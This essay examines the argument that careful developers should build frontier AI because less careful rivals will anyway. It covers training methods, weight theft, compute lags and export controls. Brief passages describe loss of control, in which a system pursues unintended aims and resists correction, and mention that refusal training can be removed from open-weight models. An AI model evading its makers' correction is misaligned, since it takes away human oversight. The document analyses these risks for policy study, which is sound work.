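# The argument that someone less careful will build dangerous AI anyway

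## The argument and its five premises

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) defend their work by arguing that a careful developer should build frontier AI because a less careful one will build it regardless. This is the anyway argument. A frontier developer is an organisation whose models are among the most capable at a given time. Those who make the argument accept that the most capable AI systems may soon be dangerous. But they say that the method for building them is common knowledge, and that a less careful company or country will build them whatever any one developer decides. On this view, a careful developer that stays out prevents nothing and gives up its chance to influence how things go. The rival is a less careful laboratory in the company version of the argument and China in the national version.

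OpenAI grew out of this reasoning. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the exchange public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it in full.

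Altman gives no reason in his email for preferring someone other than Google. Musk gave one in court, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He said that when he raised the dangers of AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page in 2015, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. This is Musk's own account, and he was seeking more than $150 billion in the case. His emails from early 2016 suggest a different worry, that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would end up with a single mind ruling the world. That worry is about concentrated power rather than carelessness, and a rival can have either fault without the other.

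Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have. The company concedes that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this a "calculated bet" and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a longer rationale. It argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how safety properties change with scale. It adds that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will have to come from large models. According to the constitution, commercial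 success also pays for this research and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. The 2023 statement acknowledges that research done for safety's sake may hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

The fullest statement of both versions is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple" and writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to make them stop. In a footnote he names the Chinese Communist Party as the greater threat.

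The danger is greater in the national version, because a careless company may cause an accident, while an authoritarian state with the strongest AI might deliberately subjugate other countries. This version also supports a different conclusion. If China will build regardless, democracies have a reason to keep some developer at the frontier, but that alone is not a reason to add another. Amodei thinks that law and industry standards could manage the race between companies inside democracies, and that withholding chips and chip-making equipment could slow the autocracies for a few years, giving democracies time to build more carefully. So he does not regard the rivals' speed as fixed. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that export controls, transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable.

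People also use the argument against campaigners, who don't build AI themselves. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI. One, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would build advanced AI first.

### How developers make a frontier model

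A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. The program compares each prediction with what actually comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of such steps, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, but it still only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely during this stage.

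Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anthropic lists compute, data and better algorithms as the three main ingredients of progress. In 2019, several of the company's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as models grow and train on more data. By then, the compute used to train the largest models had been growing roughly tenfold a year. The formula is simple in that sense, but following it is expensive, and a developer that knows it may still lack the chips.

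Whoever holds a model's weights can run it and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can watch for abuse and cut off users. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and a person with moderate skill can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

"Dangerous" here refers to two risks, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use a system to do harm they could not have done alone. Amodei's example is terrorists who kill millions with a biological weapon. In loss of control, a system pursues aims its makers never intended, and they cannot correct or stop it. Anthropic compares the overseers of such a system to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

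The anyway argument applies differently to misuse and to loss of control. A careful developer's safeguards do little to prevent misuse if a rival gives the same ability away, because the wrongdoer will go to the rival. Loss of control can start with any system, including the careful developer's, so each additional developer adds another chance of an accident.

### The premises, one at a time

Written out, the argument needs five premises:

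1. Ability: other developers can build an equally dangerous system soon.
2. Independence: they would do so at about the same time whether or not the careful developer takes part.
3. Care: those others would take fewer precautions, and the difference matters to the outcome.
4. Leverage: a careful developer at the frontier lowers total risk by more than its presence raises it.
5. Permission: if taking part makes the outcome better, taking part is morally allowed.

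A hypothetical case helps show what each premise contributes. Suppose Ash is a careful company and Birch is a careless one. If Ash stays out, Birch builds a powerful system next year, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Ash builds too, the total chance falls to 15 per cent because Birch copies Ash's safety tests. All five premises hold in this case, so Ash should build.

Suppose the ability premise is false. Birch wants to build the system but lacks the chips and some unpublished methods, and it needs fifteen years to get them. Nobody will have a dangerous system in that time unless Ash builds one, in which case there will be one next year. How long real followers have taken to catch up can be measured.

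The independence premise can fail even when Birch is able to build the system. Suppose Birch has the chips and the engineers, but its investors think the approach is unproven and want it to make something else. Then Ash demonstrates a working system, and the investors pay Birch to match it. Ash sees Birch's new project and concludes that the technology was coming anyway, although Birch started the project only because of Ash's demonstration.

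The care premise fails if Birch runs the same tests as Ash and holds back the same systems, since Ash then only duplicates what Birch would do. It also fails if Ash's extra care has no effect, because nobody yet knows how to control the system and Ash's additional tests miss the same fault that Birch's do. How much a developer's care matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic described a range of possibilities in a 2023 statement. At the optimistic end, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient and catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the system, so Anthropic says the stakes of anything it does are much lower. At the pessimistic end, nobody can control very advanced AI and nobody should build it, so a careful developer's job is to collect evidence of this and warn others. A developer's precautions directly decide the outcome only between these extremes,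 where disaster is plausible and enough work can avert it.

The leverage premise can fail even if Birch is able, independent and careless. Suppose Birch copies Ash's tests as before, which lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. But Birch now fears losing customers to Ash, so it cuts its own testing from six months to three, which adds 6 points. Ash's own system adds another 2, and the total risk rises from 20 per cent to 23. Everything Ash said about Birch was true, but the world would still have been safer without Ash. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered the race expecting that their entry would lower the total risk.

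The permission premise is an ethical claim rather than a forecast. Suppose a locksmith learns that a violent gang will rob a house tonight. If he robs it first, the family loses the same silver and nobody gets hurt. Most people would say he still may not rob it. Ash differs from the locksmith in several ways, and philosophers dispute which matter, but lowering the risk from 20 per cent to 15 does not by itself settle whether Ash may go ahead. Some of that 15 per cent is risk that Ash would impose on people who never agreed to it.

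The premises overlap a little, because a complete tally of leverage would include any speeding up of Birch that Ash causes, which is also a failure of independence. They are still worth separating, because each depends on a different kind of evidence and a developer can easily count the good it does at the frontier while taking its rivals' timetable as given. In his 2015 email, Altman goes straight from "anyway" to a plan for a new laboratory, and he doesn't discuss whether another competitor might speed up the rest.

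### Three readings of "regardless"

"A less careful developer will build it regardless" can mean that someone will build it eventually, soon, or at the same time as the careful developer would have. People easily confuse these meanings, which have very different consequences for what to do now.

Some simple algebra makes the difference visible. Let *d* be the number of years by which the careful developer's abstaining would delay the dangerous system, and let *v* be the risk that each year of delay removes, through better safety research, say, or new laws. Let *g* be the risk that taking part removes before anyone counts the lost time. Taking part lowers the total risk only if

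*g* > *v* × *d*.

In the original case Ash's participation removes 5 percentage points. Suppose that a year of delay is worth half a point (*v*). If Birch would finish at the same time, *d* is zero and Ash should build. If Birch would finish two years later, abstaining is worth 1 point, and Ash should still build. If Birch would need twenty years, abstaining is worth 10 points, twice as much as participating. The break-even point is ten years. These figures are made up, and a constant *v* is a crude assumption, but for any positive *v* a long enough delay reverses the answer.

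So the claim that someone will eventually build dangerous AI does not support building it now. It does not even support building it later without reassessing, since a developer that abstains this year can watch its rivals and enter when they come close. Grace suspects that if a halt to AI cannot last forever, people treat it as lasting no time at all. Defenders of the argument can reply that *v* is small. Grace records a version of this reply, in which safety work does the most good just before someone builds the risky system, so years gained early are worth little. That position is respectable, but it is a claim about the value of time, and it needs support beyond the claim that dangerous AI is inevitable.

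Amodei's essay contains more than one of these readings. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire. If so, someone will build it eventually, but not necessarily this decade. The argument depends on his claim that others would build it "nearly as fast", which could be false even if the one about the transistor is true. Altman's email has the same gap. He asked whether it was possible to stop humanity from ever developing AI, which doesn't address how soon it would happen. Nine months later Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, told Musk in an email, also in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that powerful ideas come from top people. If a few top people supply the missing ideas, whether they join a new laboratory may well affect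 when AI is built.

The reading "someone will at the same time" gives the strongest case for building, because abstaining would not delay the dangerous system. Anthropic has acted on something like this reading. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy Claude once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. But if Birch finishes in the same month as Ash, the world gets both Ash's careful system and Birch's careless one, so Ash cannot claim to have spared anyone the dangerous system. Ash has to show instead that being at the frontier changes what Birch does, what governments require of Birch, or how well people can defend themselves against Birch's system.

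## Which parts of AI training are public and which are secret

The ability premise depends partly on whether other developers know how to build a frontier model. The outline of Amodei's "incredibly simple" formula is public, but a developer following it has to make thousands of smaller choices. The leading American companies publish few of theirs. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from Chinese companies, which release long technical reports with their open-weight models, and from a few research institutes that publish nearly everything.

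### The ingredients

The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes its models' architecture in detail in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers. Each layer holds 384 specialised sub-networks, and only six of them process any given token (a word or piece of a word), which saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek also explains a new way for the model to look back over long texts. When reading a million tokens, the model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that the company's previous model needed.

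Other developers quickly adopt such designs. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai describes building its model around an earlier DeepSeek method for handling long texts, and DeepSeek credits OpenAI with one of the techniques that kept its own training stable. The leading closed developers disclose much less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

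Pre-training data is much less open, even among companies that release model weights. DeepSeek says it used more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, and filtered out machine-generated pages, but it describes its sources only by category. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 on the Stanford index, and Alibaba, which also releases weights, scored 26.

European law requires OpenAI to summarise its training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a summary can contain. The company ticks the box for "More than 10 trillion tokens", the largest option on the form. It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes its private datasets as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". A competitor can learn from the summary that OpenAI uses its earlier models to write training examples,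 pays experienced professionals to produce samples of office work, and trains on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The competitor would then know what kinds of data to look for, but would still have to collect the data itself.

Anyone can now study a complete method for building a strong model, though not the strongest, because two projects have published theirs. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has a 32-billion-weight base model that comes within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes 21.6 terabytes of training data for a family of models with up to 375 billion weights. It also includes the programs that built the data, which its developers call the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose. In the developers'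 own tests against four open-weight models of about the same date, the largest model came first or second on most coding and agentic tasks but trailed in expert-level science.

Scaling laws are public as equations. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's average prediction error, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other letters are constants that set how fast the error falls. Those constants depend on the data and the architecture, so each developer has to estimate its own by training many small models. The K2-Horizon team used small runs to choose its data mix and its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves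 the weights. Leading companies keep the results of such experiments secret.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), two Chinese companies that trail the leaders, also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so published research has evidently not removed their need to experiment.

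Reinforcement learning has a public algorithm and largely private tasks. In the method Z.ai adapted from DeepSeek, the model attempts the same problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The adjustment for attempt *i* depends on its advantage:

advantage = (score of attempt *i* − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

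Z.ai uses groups of 32 attempts. If eight attempts earn 1 point and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 32 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so a developer needs problems that its model can sometimes solve.

Good training problems are hard to produce in large numbers. Many are environments, which are small simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a real software project with a known fault and a test that checks the repair. Z.ai assembled more than 10,000 of these environments from real software engineering. It took some of its mathematics and science problems from public collections and wrote others with help from outside contractors. Some of its coding tasks came from internal collections. Nathan Lambert, who knows what open developers lack from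 his work on the Olmo models, complains in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) of a general lack of frontier-quality post-training recipes, especially for specialised work.

Large-cluster engineering keeps thousands of chips busy on one calculation. The chips constantly exchange results, and every moment they spend waiting wastes money. DeepSeek describes software that lets chips compute and communicate at the same time, and Z.ai describes ways of fitting more of the work into each chip's memory. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released three of its infrastructure tools along with its 2.8-trillion-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Google treats much of its cluster software as a trade secret.

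The last ingredient is know-how that engineers rarely write down, much of it about what goes wrong. DeepSeek's training runs suffered loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error. Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only until the next spike. The engineers found two remedies but say they don't fully understand why these work. Moonshot had reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that a modified version of Muon, a rule for updating the model's weights, let it train on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. DeepSeek also used Muon and still had spikes, which suggests that one company's experience can transfer poorly to another.

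Z.ai found that some fast routines for choosing which earlier tokens the model should use gave slightly inconsistent results, which broke reinforcement learning within a few steps. A slower, consistent routine fixed the problem. An engineer who had seen this before could save a new employer weeks of searching for the cause. Companies share some of these lessons in technical reports, but they have little reason to write up every failed attempt. The K2-Horizon team released the logs of 58 training runs and 380 saved copies of its models, which let outsiders study how the models were trained as well as the finished models.

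### Dual use in training

A developer can't share or build everything except the dangerous part, because a model's dangerous abilities come from the same training as the useful ones. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to find it, work out how an intruder could reach it and check that the attack no longer succeeds. A model that learns to do all this has learned most of what an attacker needs. In biology, a model that can explain why a virus failed to grow in the laboratory can help either a vaccine researcher or a person making a weapon. Because of this overlap, known as dual use, developers who compete only to build the best programming assistant also get closer to an effective hacking tool.

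Current models fit this account. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as one general model that leads in both software engineering and cybersecurity, and reports that it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The test covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3, a general model that anyone can download, and 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 also completed a separate simulated attack in one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it in six or seven. The scores do not show how much of this ability comes from general programming skill and how much from any deliberate security training.

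Developers can try to separate good uses from bad ones by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about dual-use biology from a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

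That is a good result for open-weight models, whose users can usually train refusals away. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The experiment also involved small models and a field in which much of the danger lies in specific facts. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because a model trained without any documents about attacks can still read code and notice mistakes.

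OpenAI says it changed the make-up of the pre-training data, among other things, to align Astra better. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high risk. This training is meant to control who gets knowledge that the model already has. Like filtering, such safeguards are optional, and a careless rival can leave them out.

### How the guarded parts get out

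Companies publish some of their methods, and their employees spread others. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept researchers chatting with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. According to Epoch AI, methods also spread when researchers change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and when outsiders reconstruct them from public hints.

This flow of information and people helps leading companies as well as followers. The leaders also read the open reports, and they can outbid almost anyone for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

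California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so AI companies there rely heavily on trade-secret law. That law bars engineers from taking confidential files or disclosing secrets, but it can't stop them from using their general skill and experience in their next job.

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential documents to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that they covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to build such systems. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

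A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The verdict establishes that one employee could steal a large body of cluster engineering, but not that anyone built a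 working system from the files.

Companies find it harder to prove that a rival is responsible than that a departing employee is. In September 2025 Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain xAI's source code and data-centre methods. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not described misconduct by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the departing employees, but she allowed xAI to file an amended version.

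Stolen weights would help a thief far more quickly than stolen methods. Someone who learns a training method still has to gather data and pay for a training run, whereas someone with the weights has the finished model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

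1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who attack opportunistically.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

Anthropic's published security claims fall short of the fourth level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger security intended to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers. It excluded from this aim states that single the company out and use novel attacks or compromised insiders, as a government that badly wants a frontier model is likely to do. In the national version of the anyway argument, a careful developer's own model might therefore help a rival catch up.

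Weights have one advantage for the defender, their size. The largest K2-Horizon model fills 758 gigabytes. If a company limited outgoing traffic from its servers to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need a week to send out that model, which would give the company time to notice. By contrast, someone may be able to explain an idea for a better training method in a short conversation.

### How long a secret lasts

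People who think secrets last only months can point to how quickly other developers match the leading companies' scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared open-weight and closed models for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that when a frontier company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out what it did, and that "Nothing stays secret forever". On their tests, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about five to six months to match the first models that were reliable at long computer tasks. DeepSeek judged that its 2026 model trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months.

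These figures are only indirect evidence about secrets. A follower may reach the same score by a different method, or by training on the leader's outputs, without learning what the leader did. It may also prepare for the tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

The argument that closed companies can keep their lead depends on assets that are harder to copy than ideas. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points to training on real use. Millions of people bring their work to products such as Claude Code and Codex, and the developers can learn from where the model succeeds and fails. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed companies can dominate. An engineer who changes jobs can explain the training method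 to a new employer but can't transfer the users. OpenAI says it trains on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, which makes the mechanism plausible, though Lambert presents the growing lead as a forecast. He is also surprised that the leaders' far greater resources had not already widened the gap.

The two views can both be true. Suppose a leader makes an important discovery every six months and its rivals take eight months to copy each one. No secret lasts a year, but the rivals stay eight months behind for as long as the leader keeps making discoveries. If the leader stopped, its rivals would catch up within eight months and would then have to make the next discovery themselves.

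The evidence therefore supports the ability premise as far as knowledge is concerned. Several companies already know enough to build models close to the frontier, and better secrecy would probably delay them by months rather than decades. They also need compute and time. Epoch AI doubts that copying other companies' methods can make up for having a tenth as much compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

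## How computing power delays followers

A developer that knows how to train a frontier model still has to pay for the computation. But the price of achieving a given result falls every year, so a company that can't afford to match the leader's model today may be able to in a year or two. The ability premise depends on how long that wait is, and governments can lengthen it by controlling who may buy the chips.

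### Who reaches a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model in which money buys chips, the chips perform operations, and training turns those operations into performance. AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods also raised algorithmic efficiency, the performance achieved with a given number of operations. Together these changes cut the cost of training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

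Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spender reaches capabilities nobody has had before.

Invented numbers show how the two effects combine. A giant company can afford 100 units of compute, a mid-sized one 10 and a university group 1. A certain capability takes 300 units with today's methods, and better methods cut that requirement to a third each year. The giant reaches the capability after one year, the mid-sized company after about three and the university group after about five. When the mid-sized company reaches it, the giant can already train a model with ten times the compute the capability then requires.

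The developer with the most compute will probably also reach dangerous capabilities first. In the model, followers eventually reach them too, as the ability premise requires, but the leader has them to itself for some time. Pilz and colleagues want leaders to use that time to test their models, warn governments and build defences, such as tools that find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where a better model may not find a cure for a disease that a slightly worse one helped to create.

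The order can break down in several ways. The leader may not notice what its model can do until after release. The delay disappears if the leader publishes the weights or someone steals them. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about a thousandth as many operations to train as OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Similar tools might help someone design a pathogen, and a compute gap would hardly delay anyone who wanted to build such a tool.

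### Turning a compute gap into months

Pilz and colleagues don't put a figure on the delay. A few lines of algebra, which are not theirs, give a rough one.

Let the leader have *R* times the follower's training compute at the moment when it reaches a capability. Every year, better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of *g*, and the follower multiplies its own compute by *k*. After *t* years the follower's compute can do (*g* × *k*)^*t* times as much as at the start. The follower matches the leader's old result when that number equals *R*, which gives

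lag in years = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *k*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (*R* = 10), the lag in months is:

| Growth of the follower's compute | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1) | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Doubles each year (*k* = 2) | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Fivefold each year (*k* = 5) | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Fivefold growth is slightly faster than the historical pace of the largest training runs, which doubled about every six months from 2010.

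The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so even huge gaps produce fairly modest lags. A hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one. If compute grows fivefold a year and *g* is 3, a rival with half the leader's compute is only three months behind. Amodei's claim that other companies would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" is therefore plausible for rivals of roughly the leader's size, but it is a much stronger claim about a company with a tenth of the chips.

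Algorithmic secrets lengthen the lag. If unpublished methods let the leader get *S* times as much out of each operation, *R* becomes *R* × *S*. With *S* = 3, the ten-month lag in the bottom row of the table becomes 15 months. Followers can shrink the effective gap by training on the leader's outputs.

The formula assumes that the follower lacks only compute and will have a finished model as soon as it has enough. In reality, the follower must also run experiments, hire engineers and wait for the training run to end. The right value of *R* depends on who counts as the follower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's share of the world's AI compute at about an eighth in April 2026. A government that forced its companies to pool their chips would face a much smaller gap than any one of those companies does, though it would have to take those chips away from other work.

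*g* may also differ between developers. Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that some efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute used. A small developer that adopts such a method gains less from it than the leader does. If methods improve threefold a year at the leader's scale but only twofold at the follower's, a follower whose compute isn't growing needs 40 months instead of 25 to close a tenfold gap. The access effect is then weaker than estimates from the largest models imply.

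*R* also changes over time. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest spenders have historically raised their budgets much faster than everyone else. If the leader's compute grows fivefold in a year and the follower's only doubles, a tenfold gap becomes 25-fold, and the follower will take longer to match the leader's next model than it took to match the last one. Leaders may also use their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

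### How fast training gets cheaper

The least certain number in the formula is *g*. The older evidence that Pilz and colleagues collected comes mostly from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of about 2.5 a year. For language models they had little more than individual cases. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of GPT-3's cost two years earlier, a factor of about 3.2 a year, but part of that saving came from cheaper chips.

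Later estimates of *g* for language models vary widely. One is about 3 a year, another is 6 with a range of 1 to 50, and a third is between 16 and 60. If *g* is 1, methods don't improve at all, and a follower has to close the whole gap by buying chips. If the gap is tenfold and computing power grows fivefold a year, the second estimate's range alone allows any lag from 17 months (*g* = 1) down to five months (*g* = 50).

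The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 is based on how well models predict ordinary text, which mainly reflects pre-training. The figures of 16 to 60 are based on how much less compute later models used to match an earlier model's benchmark scores. These figures also reflect better data, better post-training and anything the later developers learned from the earlier model, including its outputs. They may also reflect some preparation for the tests.

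Estimates of *g* depend heavily on the test used. Epoch AI studied DeepSeek's use of its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It found that the saving in pre-training compute was several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. An estimate based on competition mathematics would therefore make followers look far closer than one based on broad scientific knowledge.

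The higher figures are in one way more relevant to the ability premise, since followers use every shortcut they can find. But some of those shortcuts exist only because a leader got there first, so someone who relies on *g* = 16 to argue that rivals would arrive within months can't also assume that they would arrive as quickly if the leaders stayed out. With the lower figure of 3, which depends less on borrowing from leaders, a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute is between ten months and two years behind, depending on how fast it can add chips.

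### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

A tenfold gap in computing power is realistic for the national version of the argument. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as China's MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI also examines whether companies that far behind can make up the difference by using their compute better. They could invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs, but only the first would let them overtake. In each case the follower has to gain more than the leader does, because an improvement that both adopt leaves the gap at ten to one.

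Scarcity plausibly makes developers inventive. A company with few chips has good reason to look for savings, and it can risk an untested method because it loses less when a run fails. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively puts o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, at 4 × 10^25. If those numbers are right, DeepSeek built a similar model within months of o1 using a tenth of the compute.

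Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that such cases mean followers can match the leaders. Testing a new method often takes a lot of compute, because some methods work in small models and fail in large ones. OpenAI and Google, which had compute to spare, produced most of the most important innovations, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying helps followers, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, but leaders copy too. The only shortcut that clearly favours followers is training on a leader's outputs, which Epoch AI guesses narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully keep up, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin and that a breakthrough could prove the forecast wrong.

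This conclusion weakens the anyway argument less than it first appears to. Epoch AI asks whether followers can compete at the frontier, which keeps moving, but the ability premise only requires them to reach a fixed level of danger soon after the leader. A company that never catches up can still reach that level a year later. If the first dangerous system does its harm as soon as it exists, the follower's lag delays that harm by only a year.

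### Chip controls as a test

American export controls offer the nearest thing to an experiment on *R* and *k*. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Chinese developers kept releasing strong models, but they also kept getting chips, so their success doesn't show that chips matter less than the theory says. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other developers rented chips abroad. A Chinese company could legally train its model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, because it was buying a service and no chip entered China.

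The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to stop this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centres linked to work as one count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the Bureau will decide each case separately. The rule exempts compute for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose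 which products or videos to show people.

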